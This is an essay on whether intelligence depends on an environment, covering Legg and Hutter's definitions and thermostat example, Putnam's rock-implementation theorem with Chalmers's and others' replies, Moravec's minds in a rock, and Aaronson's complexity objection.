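# Whether intelligence is relative to an environment

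## What it means to call intelligence relative to an environment

Many definitions of intelligence, in both psychology and artificial intelligence, describe it as how well something achieves its goals in its environment. Taken literally, they imply that nothing is intelligent independently of an environment. Whether that is true affects how we should compare people with animals and machines, and what an intelligence score means.

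IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not have crossed a room. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. It is therefore hard to say whether Deep Blue was intelligent, since it played chess very well but could do nothing in almost any other environment.

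The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a rock as an example of something that is not a computer. Yet the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs every program of a certain broad class, provided that people may interpret its physical states however they like. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar freedom to argue that a rock contains minds. One reply is that both men left out the environment, because whatever the rock is supposedly computing makes no difference to what it does in the world around it.

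### A thermostat as an agent

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever receives those actions and returns observations, along with rewards in formal models. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

In a chilly room with a thermostat, for example, the thermostat is the agent, and the heater, air and walls are the environment. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off. In an illustration of their formal model that fits this case, Legg and Hutter have the agent observe cold, warm or hot, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3 respectively. The environment goes first and sends "cold, 0". The thermostat switches the heater on. The environment returns "warm, 1", the thermostat switches the heater off, the room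 cools, and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of everything the two have exchanged. Legg and Hutter write it as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r a reward and a an action.

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. Legg and Hutter let a policy include chance, so theirs gives a probability for each action. An ordinary thermostat has a very short policy, which ignores all of the history except the latest reading and turns the heat on if it is cold and off otherwise. The agent's goal is set by its rewards, and the rewards come from the environment, so changing the environment may change the goal too. Legg and Hutter point out that specifying the environment in full is enough to set an agent any test.

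Suppose that heating moves the reading up one step, from cold to warm or from warm to hot, and that without heating it drops one step. Starting from cold, the ordinary thermostat alternates between cold and warm and averages a reward of 0.5. In a second room the wires are crossed, so "on" cools and "off" heats. There the same thermostat reads cold, switches "on", reads cold again and never earns a reward. A thermostat with the reversed rule does well in the second room and fails in the first. A third thermostat starts with the ordinary rule and changes to the reversed one if switching "on" in the cold fails to warm the room. It needs a little of the history to do this, and it loses one cycle in the miswired room before it changes rules.

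To give each thermostat one overall score, someone has to decide how much each room counts. That decision defines a task distribution, which is a set of tasks or environments and the weight each has in the score. The long-run averages are as follows.

| Policy | Ordinary room | Miswired room | Score if the ordinary room counts 90% | Score if it counts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
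| Reversed rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Self-correcting rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Seventy-one definitions

It would be odd to call any of these thermostats intelligent, but what else they would need depends on the definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence.

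Some definitions of intelligence explicitly mention an environment. David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used IQ tests, included the ability to "deal effectively with the environment" in his definition, along with the abilities to act purposefully and think rationally. The psychologist S. S. Colvin held that a person is intelligent to the extent that he has learned, or can learn, to adjust to his environment. The engineer R. R. Gudwin went further, holding that one cannot consider how an intelligent system functions apart from its environment and concrete situation, including its goal.

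Other definitions emphasize goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Ray Kurzweil defined it as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and J. P. Das described it as the ability to plan and structure one's behaviour "with an end in view".

Other definitions name an inner capacity and don't mention the outside world. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". L. L. Thurstone also defined it as a capacity for abstraction, which he thought consisted of inhibiting impulses at an early stage. V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge, together with the knowledge a person already has.

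The sorting is rough, since McCarthy's goals are goals "in the world", but it matters for Legg and Hutter's next step. They extract three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into their own definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

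In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter write that practically all proposed definitions involve an individual interacting with an external environment, problem or situation. The word "environment" occurs in only 20 of the 71 definitions, ten of them from the 18 researchers in artificial intelligence and six from the 35 psychologists. The definitions come close to agreeing on this only if a problem or task also counts as an environment, which is how Legg and Hutter use the word. On that reading, even Terman's definition of intelligence as abstract thinking involves an environment, since there must be something to think about. Legg and Hutter separately object that Terman only moves the difficulty from defining intelligence to defining abstract thinking. They also ask whether Henmon's definition would make a library intelligent.

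Other papers draw on overlapping material but reach different conclusions. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) starts from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and arrives at four properties of the agent: motivation, prediction of its actions' consequences, understanding of causality, and learning from experience. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues for abstracting away from particular tasks, goals and species in favour of a single underlying capacity tied to analogy.

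A definition from 2026 keeps the relativity and puts a number on it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes the number N of independent outputs that a system can produce, and the length C, in bits, of a complete description of the system, and defines the system's "intelligence density" as

I = log₂N / C.

Two outputs are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The formula is meant to distinguish skill from memorising. A rock scores about zero, and a lookup table with 1,024 independent answers of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001. Larger tables score even lower because each new answer makes the description longer. A multiplication program has a fixed length however long the numbers it multiplies, so its score keeps rising as the numbers grow.

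Choi writes I as if it were a property of the system alone, but holds that it is always relative to some domain of inputs and outputs. Choi compares it to temperature, which physicists define relative to a chosen set of degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent ways in which a system can move or store energy). The choice of domain can change which system scores higher. At telling whether two bits differ, a logic gate with a four-bit description scores 0.25, while a large language model with about a trillion parameters scores almost zero. When the domain is widened to language and arithmetic, the gate no longer scores higher.

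Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes another definition, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. A system that only observes could have the first ability, but the second seems to require an environment that can reward the system. Chen also cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, it makes little sense to ask whether the replacement is right, and more sense to ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals. If Carnap was correct, nobody can show that intelligence is relative to an environment just by producing a definition that mentions one, because the definition has to be judged by what it helps people explain and measure.

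### Three claims

"Intelligence is relative to an environment" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide between them.

The existence claim is that a system is intelligent only in relation to some environment. It concerns whether a thing is intelligent at all, where "intelligent" means something like having thought or reason. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) distinguishes this sense from the one people use when they call one person more intelligent than another.

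The existence claim has a strong form, on which intelligence needs an actual environment, and a weaker form, on which it needs only facts about what the system would do in various environments. An opponent might object that a mathematician asleep in a dark room is surely still intelligent, but this is a problem for the strong form only. A defender of the weaker form can compare intelligence to fragility, since a wine glass packed in a box is still fragile in the sense that it would break if something struck it. Legg and Hutter write that an agent with no goal to pursue might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

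The psychologist Hans Eysenck, whose definition is in Legg and Hutter's collection, distinguished three meanings of "intelligence". Intelligence A is the biological basis of mental ability in the brain, B is what shows in real-life behaviour, along with everything that influences it, and C is performance on tests. Readers who have A in mind will quickly judge the existence claim false, while those thinking of B will find it obviously true.

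The ranking claim is that which of two systems is more intelligent depends on the environments one chooses. Leaving aside whether reward in two rooms counts as intelligence, the claim holds for the ordinary and reversed thermostats, because swapping the weights on the rooms reverses their order. It fails when either is compared with the self-correcting thermostat, which ranks first whenever both rooms have some weight. The remaining question is how often the claim holds for pairs of systems that people care about.

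The length of a test can also change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first leads by about 90 to 36. On their figures, the two would draw level at 640 cycles, and by 1,000 the explorer would lead by 936 to 900. The agents and the environment are the same throughout, so a full description of a test has to include how long it lasts.

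The reporting claim, the most modest of the three, is that an intelligence score means nothing until someone states its task distribution. A score of 0.45 in the table above could belong to the ordinary thermostat or to its exact opposite. An IQ score also needs a stated scale. According to Legg and Hutter, American tests commonly use a standard deviation of 15 and European ones 25, so the same performance, two standard deviations above the mean, would be 130 on one scale and 150 on the other. Converting between scales is easy, but knowing the scale doesn't tell a reader what the person was asked to do.

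One can accept any one of these claims without the others. For example, a plank has a length whether or not anyone owns a ruler, and if it is longer than another plank in inches, it is also longer in centimetres. But a carpenter who hears only that the plank is "3 long" can't know its length without the unit. So for length, the counterpart of the reporting claim is true, and the counterparts of the other two are false.

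Something like the existence claim can hold without the ranking claim. A body has weight only in a gravitational field, but whichever of two bodies is heavier on Earth is also heavier on the Moon. The ranking claim can also hold by itself. Two runners still have their muscles and lungs when they aren't racing, but which of them is the better runner may depend on the distance.

Which of two liquids boils at a lower temperature can depend on the pressure. Ethanol boils at a slightly lower temperature than benzene at ordinary air pressure, but at a higher one in a partial vacuum. A cook can still say that water boils at 100 °C without naming a pressure, because everyone assumes the same one. A bare intelligence score could be just as informative if there were a single natural or agreed task distribution, even if rankings changed under other distributions. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, which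 weights all computable environments by their simplicity, is one attempt to supply such a distribution.

### Finite automata and Turing machines

The arguments about rocks depend on what it takes for a physical object to run a program, and two abstract machines help explain this. A finite automaton has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, often in response to an input. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile, and a push locks it again. An even simpler automaton just alternates between two states, 0 and 1. A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it cannot keep an exact count of something that may go on forever.

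A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, removes that limit by adding an endless tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and its rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that uses two rules. In the first state, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second state. In the second state, it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. On a blank tape, it prints 0101… forever.

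The same entry describes a machine that adds. It represents 3 as four 1s and 4 as five 1s, with a 0 between them. To add the numbers, the machine replaces the 0 with a 1 and erases two of the other 1s, leaving eight 1s, which represent 7. Turing also showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. Most computer scientists also accept Turing and Alonzo Church's thesis that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

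All of this is mathematics, and applying it to a physical system requires an account of implementation, the relation between the system and the abstract machine or computation it carries out. On the loosest account, a system implements a computation if its physical states can be matched to the abstract ones so that the steps correspond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, then on this account the rock has implemented four steps of the automaton that alternates between 0 and 1.

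## Putnam's proof that a rock implements every finite automaton

Hilary Putnam generalized the trick of labelling a rock's temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1 into a theorem that a rock implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. He used it to argue against a theory of mind that he had founded.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role among a creature's inputs, outputs and other mental states. Pain, for example, is roughly whatever state injury tends to cause and that makes the creature wince and want relief. It doesn't matter whether neurons or something else plays that role. Putnam developed the view in "Minds and Machines" (1960) and "The Nature of Mental States" (1967).

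In *Robots* (1964), which came between those two papers, Putnam imagined a community of robots that speak English but know nothing about their own construction. When one of them sees something red, a circuit inside it called flip-flop 72 switches on, and the robot correctly says that something looks red, without knowing that it has any flip-flops. Other robots might have different hardware but the same psychology, and they could all correctly report the "sensation" of red. So having the sensation can't be the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on.

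Putnam also objected to behaviourism, which equates mental states with dispositions to behave. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had treated knowing something as a set of such dispositions. Putnam replied that a person will give the correct answer only if she both knows it and wants to give it. Neither state has its own pattern of behaviour, so a theory has to describe mental states partly by how they relate to each other.

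A finite automaton is convenient for making this precise, because its rules can specify outputs as well as states without specifying what the machine is made of. If having a mind means implementing the right automaton, whether a rock has a mind depends on what counts as implementing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the loosest account of implementation, which the warming rock satisfied, to Putnam's own papers of 1960 and 1967.

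### The proof

Putnam published the theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes much of the proof and reconstructs the rest. The theorem is about ordinary open systems, which are everyday objects, such as rocks, that outside influences can reach.

The proof relies on maximal states. An object's maximal state is its complete physical condition at an instant. Putnam assumes that an ordinary open system is never in the same maximal state twice, because light and gravity from some natural clock always reach it and affect it differently at different times. Chalmers suspects that these influences might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the assumption because a theorem about all objects that never repeat a maximal state would still be striking.

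Putnam's example covers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and it goes as follows.

1. Divide the period into seven intervals of a minute each.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, let s₂ be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no maximal state recurs, these sets don't overlap, and the rock is in exactly one of them at any moment.
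3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so if it starts in A it must go through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Logicians call a definition of this kind a disjunction.
5. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa, exactly as the automaton requires.

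The procedure works for any finite automaton. Applied to the same seven minutes, it also shows that the rock implements a machine that cycles through three states, P, Q and R.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | P | Q | R | P | Q | R | P |

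Putnam needs to assume that the rock never repeats a maximal state. If its maximal state at 12:01 could be the same as at 12:00, that one state would have to count as both A and B. He also argues that being in state a causes the rock to move to state b, because someone who knew the rock's state, the laws of nature and everything that reached the rock's surface during those minutes could calculate every state it would pass through.

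Chalmers declines to rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is a list of unrelated conditions Putnam has grouped together, not a real physical state. Nobody has an objective test for which states are natural, and such a test would be necessary if having a mind is to be an objective matter. He also rejects the objection that the states change with time, because Putnam uses the clock only to pick out sets of physical conditions, and those sets stay the same at all times.

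If functionalism and the theorem are both true, then rocks have minds. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, points out that human brains are in trouble too, because a single brain would implement infinitely many different automata, each with a claim to be a separate mind. Putnam took this as a refutation of functionalism. (Hans Moravec, starting from a similar freedom of interpretation, accepted the minds in the rock.)

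Putnam needs the environment to keep disturbing the rock so that the rock never repeats a state, but the rock doesn't have to respond to the environment in any particular way.

### Adding inputs and outputs

The automata discussed so far have no inputs or outputs. Putnam didn't claim that a rock also implements automata that have them, since a rock won't answer a question when the automaton would. He held that people can't label a physical system's inputs and outputs as freely as its inner states, because their purposes generally restrict which labels are acceptable.

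Putnam argued that a system implements every automaton that has the same relation between inputs and outputs as the system does. The proof is almost the same as the proof for a rock. The system's inner states never repeat, so one can label each with the state the automaton would be in at that time, and the outputs are right by assumption.

This result is weaker than the theorem about rocks, but an example from Chalmers shows why it is still surprising. One machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime, then prints 0 in either case. If Putnam is right, any system that implements the first machine also implements the second, although no calculation about primes seems to happen inside that system.

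Putnam concluded that functionalism, if it were correct, "would imply behaviorism". Under functionalism, having a mind means implementing the right automaton. By Putnam's proof, anything that behaves in the right way implements that automaton, so behaving in the right way would be enough for having a mind. His reply to Ryle had depended on the inner states and their relations to one another. But if anything with the right behaviour also has those relations, functionalism adds nothing to what Ryle had already said.

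Judging systems by how well they do in a fixed environment rules out Putnam's rock, because success depends on a system's policy, and a rock's policy is poor wherever it has to act. But two machines with the same policy will do equally well in every environment, however different they are inside. Choosing more environments, or harder ones, therefore can't distinguish between two machines that both print only zeros.

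How serious this problem is depends on what someone means by "intelligent". Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at achieving goals, so two systems with the same policy are equally intelligent, however they work inside. If intelligence also requires the right kind of inner process, then specifying an environment isn't enough to determine whether a system is intelligent.

Fixing the environment also helps only if people fix the labels at its boundary in advance. If anyone may decide afterwards that a slight warming of the rock meant "yes" and a slight cooling "no", the rock can answer questions. A single run isn't enough either, since a tape recorder could produce the right replies in one particular conversation. Putnam's condition must therefore also cover what the system would do with other inputs. So the argument relies on the weaker form of the existence claim, which doesn't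 require an actual environment.

### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers thinks Putnam neglected what the rock would have done in other circumstances. To genuinely implement the automaton, he argues, the rock must go on to state b whenever it is in state a, however it got there, and not just happen to have done so on one morning.

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. The first is that its steps aren't reliable. Putnam calculates the rock's path using information about everything that would reach its surface during the next minute, which amounts to assuming the result. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have moved to a state that was neither a nor b.

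Putnam's proof also fails to account for states that the rock never visits. Suppose the automaton has further rules, on which C leads to D and D to E. During Putnam's seven minutes the rock never enters a state labelled C, so nothing about it corresponds to those rules. He has matched the rock to a trace, the record of a single run, which many different automata could have produced.

Putnam had anticipated something like this objection. He replied that claims about what would have happened depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers answers that he doesn't need to compare worlds, because he requires only a lawful connection between states. A force that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, wouldn't count as a law of gravity.

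### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof himself. He assumed that the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that can take many positions and stays where it is set. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a mark on the surface as the dial.

Now take an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. This labelling satisfies all four rules:

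| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The dial is actually at 1, so the rock goes through ABAB. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have started in C, gone on to D and then joined the loop. As long as the clock never runs out, every rule holds for every labelled state, including states the rock never enters, and the same method works for any automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a clock and a dial, so he concedes that Putnam's result still holds in a slightly weaker form.

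Chalmers denies that Putnam's result matters for minds. An automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it enters a loop, which even a wind-up toy can do. He says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way.

A person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed seems to be a counterexample, because such a person can still think. Chalmers replies that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex could count as input in place of light and sound, and would change the person's inner states in the appropriate ways. This moves the boundary between the system and its surroundings inward, so what counts as the agent's environment isn't always obvious and might sometimes include part of the body.

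Inputs make Putnam's task harder, because the automaton's next state should depend on them, but a clock runs the same way whatever they are. Chalmers gets around this by imagining a system with an input memory, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then label each of its states with the automaton state that the corresponding sequence would have led to.

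A device that always prints 0 and makes a separate mark for each input therefore implements the machine that tests for primes once someone adds a dial. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it. Similarly, any two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial in a pocket. Chalmers has thus defended functionalism against the rock example, which doesn't behave like a person anyway. But if a mind is just a finite automaton, Putnam's second conclusion is nearly intact.

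### Machines with parts

Chalmers argues that the problem arises because the states of an ordinary finite automaton have no internal structure, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He therefore proposes the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each component, with rules for how each component's next value depends on the current ones. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must influence each other as the rules require.

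Suppose a machine has two components, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step X takes Y's old value, and Y takes the opposite of X's old value. With X written first, the machine cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10. As an ordinary automaton this is a loop of four states, and Putnam could find it in any rock by labelling the rock's states in successive minutes. As a combinatorial-state automaton it requires separate parts of the rock to represent X and Y. If somebody altered only the part representing X, the part representing Y would have to change at the next step, and ordinary rocks don't contain parts that work like that.

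An input memory could in principle rescue Putnam's argument again, if every component kept a record of the previous state of every other component. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers notes that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. A brain has vastly more components, so a false implementation of a brain would reach that size within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

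This is a strong reply to worries about actual rocks, but it is incomplete. Chalmers admits that his definition still includes these impossibly large systems, and he thinks an adequate definition should exclude them. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may store the same component in different places at different times. He left both problems open.

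Chalmers's account allows one object to implement several computations. If one computer ran two sufficiently advanced programs at once, he would expect two minds. The philosopher John Searle had claimed that his wall implements the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation, and had concluded that computation depends on the observer. Chalmers grants that an observer can choose among the computations a system implements, but holds that whether it implements a given one is objective, and that the wall almost certainly doesn't implement WordStar.

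### Do unused possibilities matter?

Critics of Chalmers have asked why a mind should depend on what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bishop (2004) presses this point in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* with a deliberately weakened version of Putnam's argument.

Suppose a robot's program makes it conscious, and that we have a record of all its inputs over a few minutes. The program has a rule that sends the robot from state A to state B if the input is positive and to C otherwise. On this occasion the input was positive, so the robot did not take the branch to C. With the inputs fixed, every such rule has only one outcome, and the run is a single sequence of states. Putnam's method can map that sequence onto the states of a cup of tea, without the explosion in size that would come from including the other branches. Bishop argues that if going through the right states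 is enough for consciousness, then the tea is conscious too. He regards that as absurd, so he rejects the idea that running a program could produce experience.

He answers the point about counterfactuals by imagining a row of robots looking at a bright red square. The first robot has the full program, and each robot after it has one more branch point replaced by the single path that this input triggers. All the robots go through the same states. It is hard to see how deleting unused rules could end an experience, or at which robot that would happen.

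The argument has much less force against intelligence, whatever it shows about consciousness. Bishop distinguishes having an experience from being able to recognise strings of symbols, and he allows that a machine may count as recognising strings only if it would also get other strings right. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is this kind of ability. Deleting the robot's unused forks would make it less capable, even if nobody ever shows it a blue square, because it would fail if someone did.

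### Other theories of implementation

B. Jack Copeland, whose reply also dates from 1996, differed from Chalmers by objecting to the order in which Putnam works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland thinks a genuine computational description begins with the physical states, fixes what each represents, and then keeps to that mapping while the computation generates further descriptions of the system. Putnam starts from a finished computation and defines the rock's states to fit it, so whoever constructs the mapping has already done the computing. Copeland agrees with Chalmers, though, that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise.

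On causal accounts of implementation, including Chalmers's own, each physical state must cause the next. A rock warming in the sun doesn't meet this condition, because the sun causes each rise in temperature, not the rock's temperature a moment earlier. Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that the physical conditions grouped as one state should resemble each other. He thus returns to the objection about unnatural groupings, which Chalmers thought too hard to make precise.

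On Gualtiero Piccinini's stricter, mechanistic account, a computer is a system of organised parts whose function is to process something according to rules that don't depend on the particular material. A rock's parts have no such function, so it computes nothing. The account also explains how a computer can make mistakes. If a calculator malfunctions and gives 5 for 2 + 2, a purely causal account seems to imply that it has correctly computed some other mathematical function, whereas Piccinini can say that it has failed to add.

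More recently, Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson have tried to explain what is wrong with Putnam's mapping in terms of information. They summarise the central requirement of their book, *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. The requirement, which they call physical-computational equivalence, is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about how the computation unfolds as the abstract state it corresponds to.

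In Putnam's example, someone who learns that the automaton is in A knows only that B comes next, but someone who learns that the rock is in s₅ knows that four steps have happened and two remain. The mapping fails because the rock's states carry too much information. This gives an answer to the question Chalmers set aside, about when a grouping of physical states is illegitimate, without requiring anyone to say which states are natural.

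Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject an automaton argument inspired by Chalmers on the same ground. They call a description "weak" if it only matches states and lawful transitions, "robust" if it also satisfies the requirement about information, and "strong" if an agent can also use the system for computing. The automaton argument provides at most a weak description. Chalmers accepts that everything implements some trivial automaton, but Anderson and Piccinini hold that some physical systems compute nothing. Kersten admires the book but finds that it says little about how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models, and wonders what role remains for the older mechanistic account.

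All of these theories look for the difference between a rock and a computer in the objects themselves, but other theories also consider what is outside them. On semantic accounts, only a system that processes representations can compute, and some philosophers hold that what the representations stand for helps determine which computation it performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different liquid that looks just like it. These philosophers think the two systems are in different computational states because their inner symbols stand for different liquids, while their opponents think the computation is the same in both. If the first group is right, what a system computes depends partly on where it is.

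The philosopher Mark Sprevak also looked outside the object for what makes it a computer. In a talk described in the University of Pittsburgh's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), he went through seven responses to Putnam and Searle and thought two the most promising. One is that a thing becomes a computer when people decide they can use it as one, and nothing is a computer as a plain fact about the world. The other, his own, is that computers work on representations that somebody has created. If aliens worked out suitable representations in a brick wall, the wall could be their computer, even though it isn't ours.

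*Computation in Context* (2024) makes a related claim, that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. Once the context has settled how to regard the system, whether it implements the computation is no longer trivial. On this view, "This rock implements the automaton" would be incomplete without a way of regarding the rock, just as an intelligence score is incomplete without its task distribution.

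## Moravec's minds in a rock and the reply from the environment

Putnam considered the theory refuted because it implied that a rock has a mind. Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion about rocks by thinking about computer simulations, but he accepted it. He set out the argument in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), a revision of a 1996 essay.

### Decoding a clock

Moravec starts with a brain in a vat. Machinery keeps it alive and connects it to a simulated body in a simulated world. Doctors might replace damaged parts of the brain with simulations that function the same way, until no tissue remained. The patient would then be a program living in a simulated world inside a computer.

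How the computer worked would make no difference to the patient. It could run fast, slowly or with long interruptions, and it could store its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, in binary or in Roman numerals. People who simulate the weather have less freedom, because they need to turn the computer's numbers into pictures of clouds, and a format that was too strange would make this slow and expensive. A simulation with somebody living in it doesn't have to produce pictures.

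Moravec then argues that a process encodes a simulation if there is some way to decode it. A decoding maps the states of the process to views of a simulated world or mind that would mean something to an observer. Some decodings are easy to compute and others are hopelessly impractical, but he sees "no obvious cutoff point" between them. Faster computers, new mathematics or an alien translator might make an impractical decoding practical, and people have wrongly dismissed foreign languages as gibberish. He therefore proposes to accept every decoding that is mathematically possible.

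One mathematically possible decoding is a huge lookup table that lists a view for every state of the process. Such a table can turn anything into anything. Moravec's example is a clock together with a playbook that describes a world tick by tick. Here are the first few lines of two playbooks for the same clock.

| Clock | First playbook | Second playbook |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Ada hears rain | Two players set up a chessboard |
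| 12:01 | Ada looks for her umbrella | White moves a pawn |
| 12:02 | Ada goes out | Black moves a knight |

By Moravec's definition, the clock simulates both worlds. A rock would simulate them equally well, with the jostling of its atoms in place of the ticks. He writes that, given the right playbook, this jostling "can be seen as the operation of a complex, self-aware mind".

The argument's conclusion that there is no cutoff doesn't follow from the lack of an obvious one. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but noon still isn't night. Perhaps some decodings are borderline and others clearly shouldn't count.

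Moravec notices that the clock contributes very little, because anyone can read the playbook at any speed without looking at the clock. Nothing physical then seems to be running the simulation, so he asks in what sense the simulated world exists. He answers with Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. According to Moravec, minds are abstract relationships of the same sort, and a brain, a robot or a book is "just a way of peeking at them". On this view, the rock and its playbook offer one more view of a mind that already exists, rather than producing it.

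Moravec accepts that if every possible mind already exists, so does every possible episode of suffering, and that people who run a realistic simulation of someone in agony aren't necessarily more wicked than a novelist with an unhappy character. He still thinks cruelty to real people matters more, but only because it is more likely to have bad effects on our own future. Anyone who finds these conclusions intolerable has a reason to reject one of his premises, as Putnam rejected functionalism.

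### Scripts for every history

Moravec argues that interactivity does not separate a running simulation from a playbook, because a book can be interactive too. Some old textbooks told students who had answered A to turn to page 56 and those who had answered B to turn to page 79. A long enough book of this kind could contain a response to anything a person might do. He concludes that any interactive mechanism, including a robot or a human being, is mathematically just a compact encoding of a script with responses to all possible input histories.

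Such a script is essentially a policy written out in full. If an agent receives only a yes or a no at each step, then after 100 steps it could have received any of 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) sequences of observations, and the script needs an entry for each.

A script of this kind also avoids the objection that Putnam's mapping covered only a single run. But the script isn't in the rock. Moravec says that interaction requires a "conduit" to carry information both ways between the simulation and the outside world. If someone connected a rock to such a conduit and asked the rock a question, the conduit would have to receive the question, look up the reply and deliver it, and it could do all this just as well with a different rock or no rock at all.

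### The cost of decoding

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned this suspicion into a test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He discusses a waterfall instead of a rock and is answering Putnam and Searle, but his objection applies equally to Moravec's table.

Take n possible initial states of the waterfall, s₁ to sₙ, and suppose that the laws of physics turn each sᵢ into a different final state tᵢ. Choose n chess positions, each with a different best move. Let sᵢ stand for the i-th position and tᵢ for its best move. Under these labels the waterfall plays perfect chess, since it always goes from a position to its best move.

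Anyone who tried to win a game this way would already need to know the best moves in order to label the final states. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. He has no proof, and says that being certain would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls, but he considers it overwhelmingly likely that the translation between waterfall states and chess moves would do all the computation.

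Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computations need, had met the same difficulty. They wanted to pick out the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently. They call a problem hardest if a program that can look up answers to it can solve all the others, but they have to restrict that program. Any efficient program could otherwise solve the others by itself and ignore the answers it looks up, so every problem in the group would count as hardest. Theorists usually limit the program's memory to roughly the logarithm of the length of its input, which is about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Most believe that this is too little to solve all the problems unaided, though nobody has proved it.

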